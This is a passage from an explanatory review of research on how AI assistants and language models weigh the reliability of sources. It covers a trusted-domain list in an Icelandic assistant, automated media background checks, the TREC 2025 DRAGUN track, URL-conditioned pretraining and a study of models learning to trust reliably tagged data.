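The web version's prompt included a long list of trusted domains. Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions again with and without the list, and found that it raised the share of citations going to listed domains from 12 to 21 per cent. About four in five citations still went elsewhere. An unlisted page isn't necessarily a bad one, so the experiment measures how closely the assistant followed the list, not how good its sources were. It does show that a rule in a prompt works more like a suggestion. To enforce it, the developer would have to block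 unlisted pages in the search software.

When a search blocks every source not on an approved list, its results depend on the quality of that list. An Icelandic fact-checking project's list of "reputable news outlets" included the website of European Movement Ireland, a pro-EU group, but not RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. Enforcing the list would have excluded RÚV altogether.

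The service never cited RÚV in its 287 web answers. The later runs cited it 50 times with the list and 50 times without. The model, questions and search tool were the same, but the runs took place a few days apart and collected citations in a different format. Either difference may have mattered more than the list did, so developers need to audit the exact system the public will use.

Einarsson and colleagues are wary of approved lists because whoever maintains one gains considerable editorial power. They suggest showing users where answers come from, having independent experts label sources, or letting users choose which sites to search. An easier improvement would be to let the web version also cite Evrópuvefur's own archive, which they deliberately kept off the list for the test.

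### Asking what others say about a source

A person who doesn't recognise a website can look up who runs it. Teachers call this lateral reading, because the reader leaves the page to see what others say about it. Schlichtkrull (2024) tried to automate this in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*. A media background check is a short text about a source that covers things such as its owner, funding, known biases and any failed fact checks.

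He collected 6,709 such texts from Media Bias/Fact Check, removed the ratings, and asked two small models to write their own versions. Each model worked first from memory and then with Google results, from which he excluded Media Bias/Fact Check. He measured how many of the original's facts each new version contained.

| Model | Facts recalled from memory | Facts recalled with search |
|---|---|---|
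| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.4% | 25.1% |

The automatic scoring made mistakes, so even the original texts scored only 84.1 per cent against themselves. Even allowing for that, the models missed most of the facts. Schlichtkrull says search greatly improved performance, but the gains were only 3.4 and 0.7 percentage points. Both models are now very old, and a current assistant would probably find many more of the facts.

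Incomplete background checks were still useful. Eleven researchers in language technology answered questions using two web pages that contradicted each other. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), they rated the difficulty of deciding which page to trust at 2.88 without the checks and 1.95 with them.

Schlichtkrull then had GPT-4 answer questions from one page at a time, with and without a check on the page's source. The researchers preferred the answer with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one without it in 26, and rated the other 29 equal. They also rated the answers with checks as less misleading. But they were judging their impressions of the answers, not whether the answers were true. When asked which answer gave a better understanding of the topic, they chose the one with the check 69 times and the one without it 56 times, a difference that could be due to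 chance.

A background check relies on sources that may need checking too, and so on. Schlichtkrull accepts this and says the process can only establish trust for a user who already trusts some sources. Nearly everyone does, so this is a smaller problem than it sounds. A bigger limitation is that the check describes a publisher. For the dishwasher post, it would describe the company that owns the forum, but the user needs to know whether the member who wrote the post has ever repaired a dishwasher.

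### The DRAGUN track

TREC, a long-running series of search technology evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST, tested the same idea on a larger scale in 2025. *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*, by Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, describes two tasks based on 30 news articles. For each article, a system had to write the ten questions a careful reader should ask, then a report of up to 250 words to help that reader judge the article. The report had to cite passages from a fixed collection of 11 million web documents and wasn't supposed to declare the article true or false.

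Human assessors first researched each article themselves, sometimes for several hours. They listed the questions that mattered, with short answers, and gave each question 4, 2 or 1 points for importance. If a question has k short answers, a report earns

(credit for the answer ÷ k) × importance

for each of them, where the credit is 1 for a full match and 0.5 for a partial one. For an article in The Verge about a lawsuit against Apple, one 4-point question was what The Verge is, and it had three short answers. A report that partly covered one of them got 0.5 ÷ 3 × 4, or 0.67 points. The final score is the share of all available points.

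The best set of questions came from Perplexity's Deep Research tool and scored 0.354. The best report, from the organisers' own system using GPT-4.1, scored 0.230. Reports seldom contradicted the assessors' answers, and the best one scored just 0.013 on that measure. The organisers conclude that the main problem is focus. What the systems wrote was mostly accurate, but often not what experts wanted to know.

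No report could have scored close to 1, because there was a word limit and the assessors had used the live web while the systems had a fixed collection. A report that covers little also has few chances to contradict anything. The best report earned about 18 times as much credit for matches as it lost to contradictions, which is respectable but not spectacular.

The answer key also relies on familiar sources. Two of the three short answers about The Verge came from Media Bias/Fact Check, including that it has "high factual reporting", and the third came from Wikipedia. A system that did well on that question would have shown that it could find the established opinion of The Verge. That opinion is useful to a reader, but the question doesn't independently test whether it is right.

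### Training models to notice sources

Prompts can make models somewhat better at taking sources into account, and fine-tuning has reduced the effect of repetition on one small model. Ahdritz and Kleiman also suggest the more ambitious approach of labeling the training text with its source.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each training document's web address in front of its text. They left the addresses out for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it learns) performed as well as an ordinary one trained on 50% more data. The largest model they tried had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

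The addresses also gave users some control. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's output less toxic, and starting it with an invented address that sounded like a quiz site improved its answers to common knowledge questions. The model had learned to associate addresses with kinds of text, but this doesn't show that it had learned which addresses to believe. Scrambled addresses, from which the model could learn only that certain documents came from the same place, improved training about as much as real ones. The experiments also didn't test whether the model would choose a figure from Britannica over one from a short story.

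Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested trust more directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, then fine-tuned a model on definitions linking each string to a person, along with questions and answers about those people. Every definition began with one of two meaningless tags, one used for definitions that agreed with the questions and answers and the other for definitions that didn't.

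The researchers next trained the model on new definitions, some with the first tag and some with the second, this time without questions and answers. Afterwards it answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had the first tag. It had learned more from text with the tag of a source that had been right before, although nobody had told it what the tags meant.

The main experiments used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and data far tidier than the web's, since one tag always went with correct definitions and the other with wrong ones. A real forum might be right 60 per cent of the time and a newspaper 95 per cent, which is a much weaker signal. The result also concerns what a model learns during training, so it doesn't show how the model would treat a page it retrieves later.

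Scaling this up is also difficult because the researchers supplied the correct answers in the experiment, whereas a model that trains on the open web can only compare each source with everything else it reads. It would presumably learn to trust sources that agree with the majority, even on questions where most websites have copied the same mistake.
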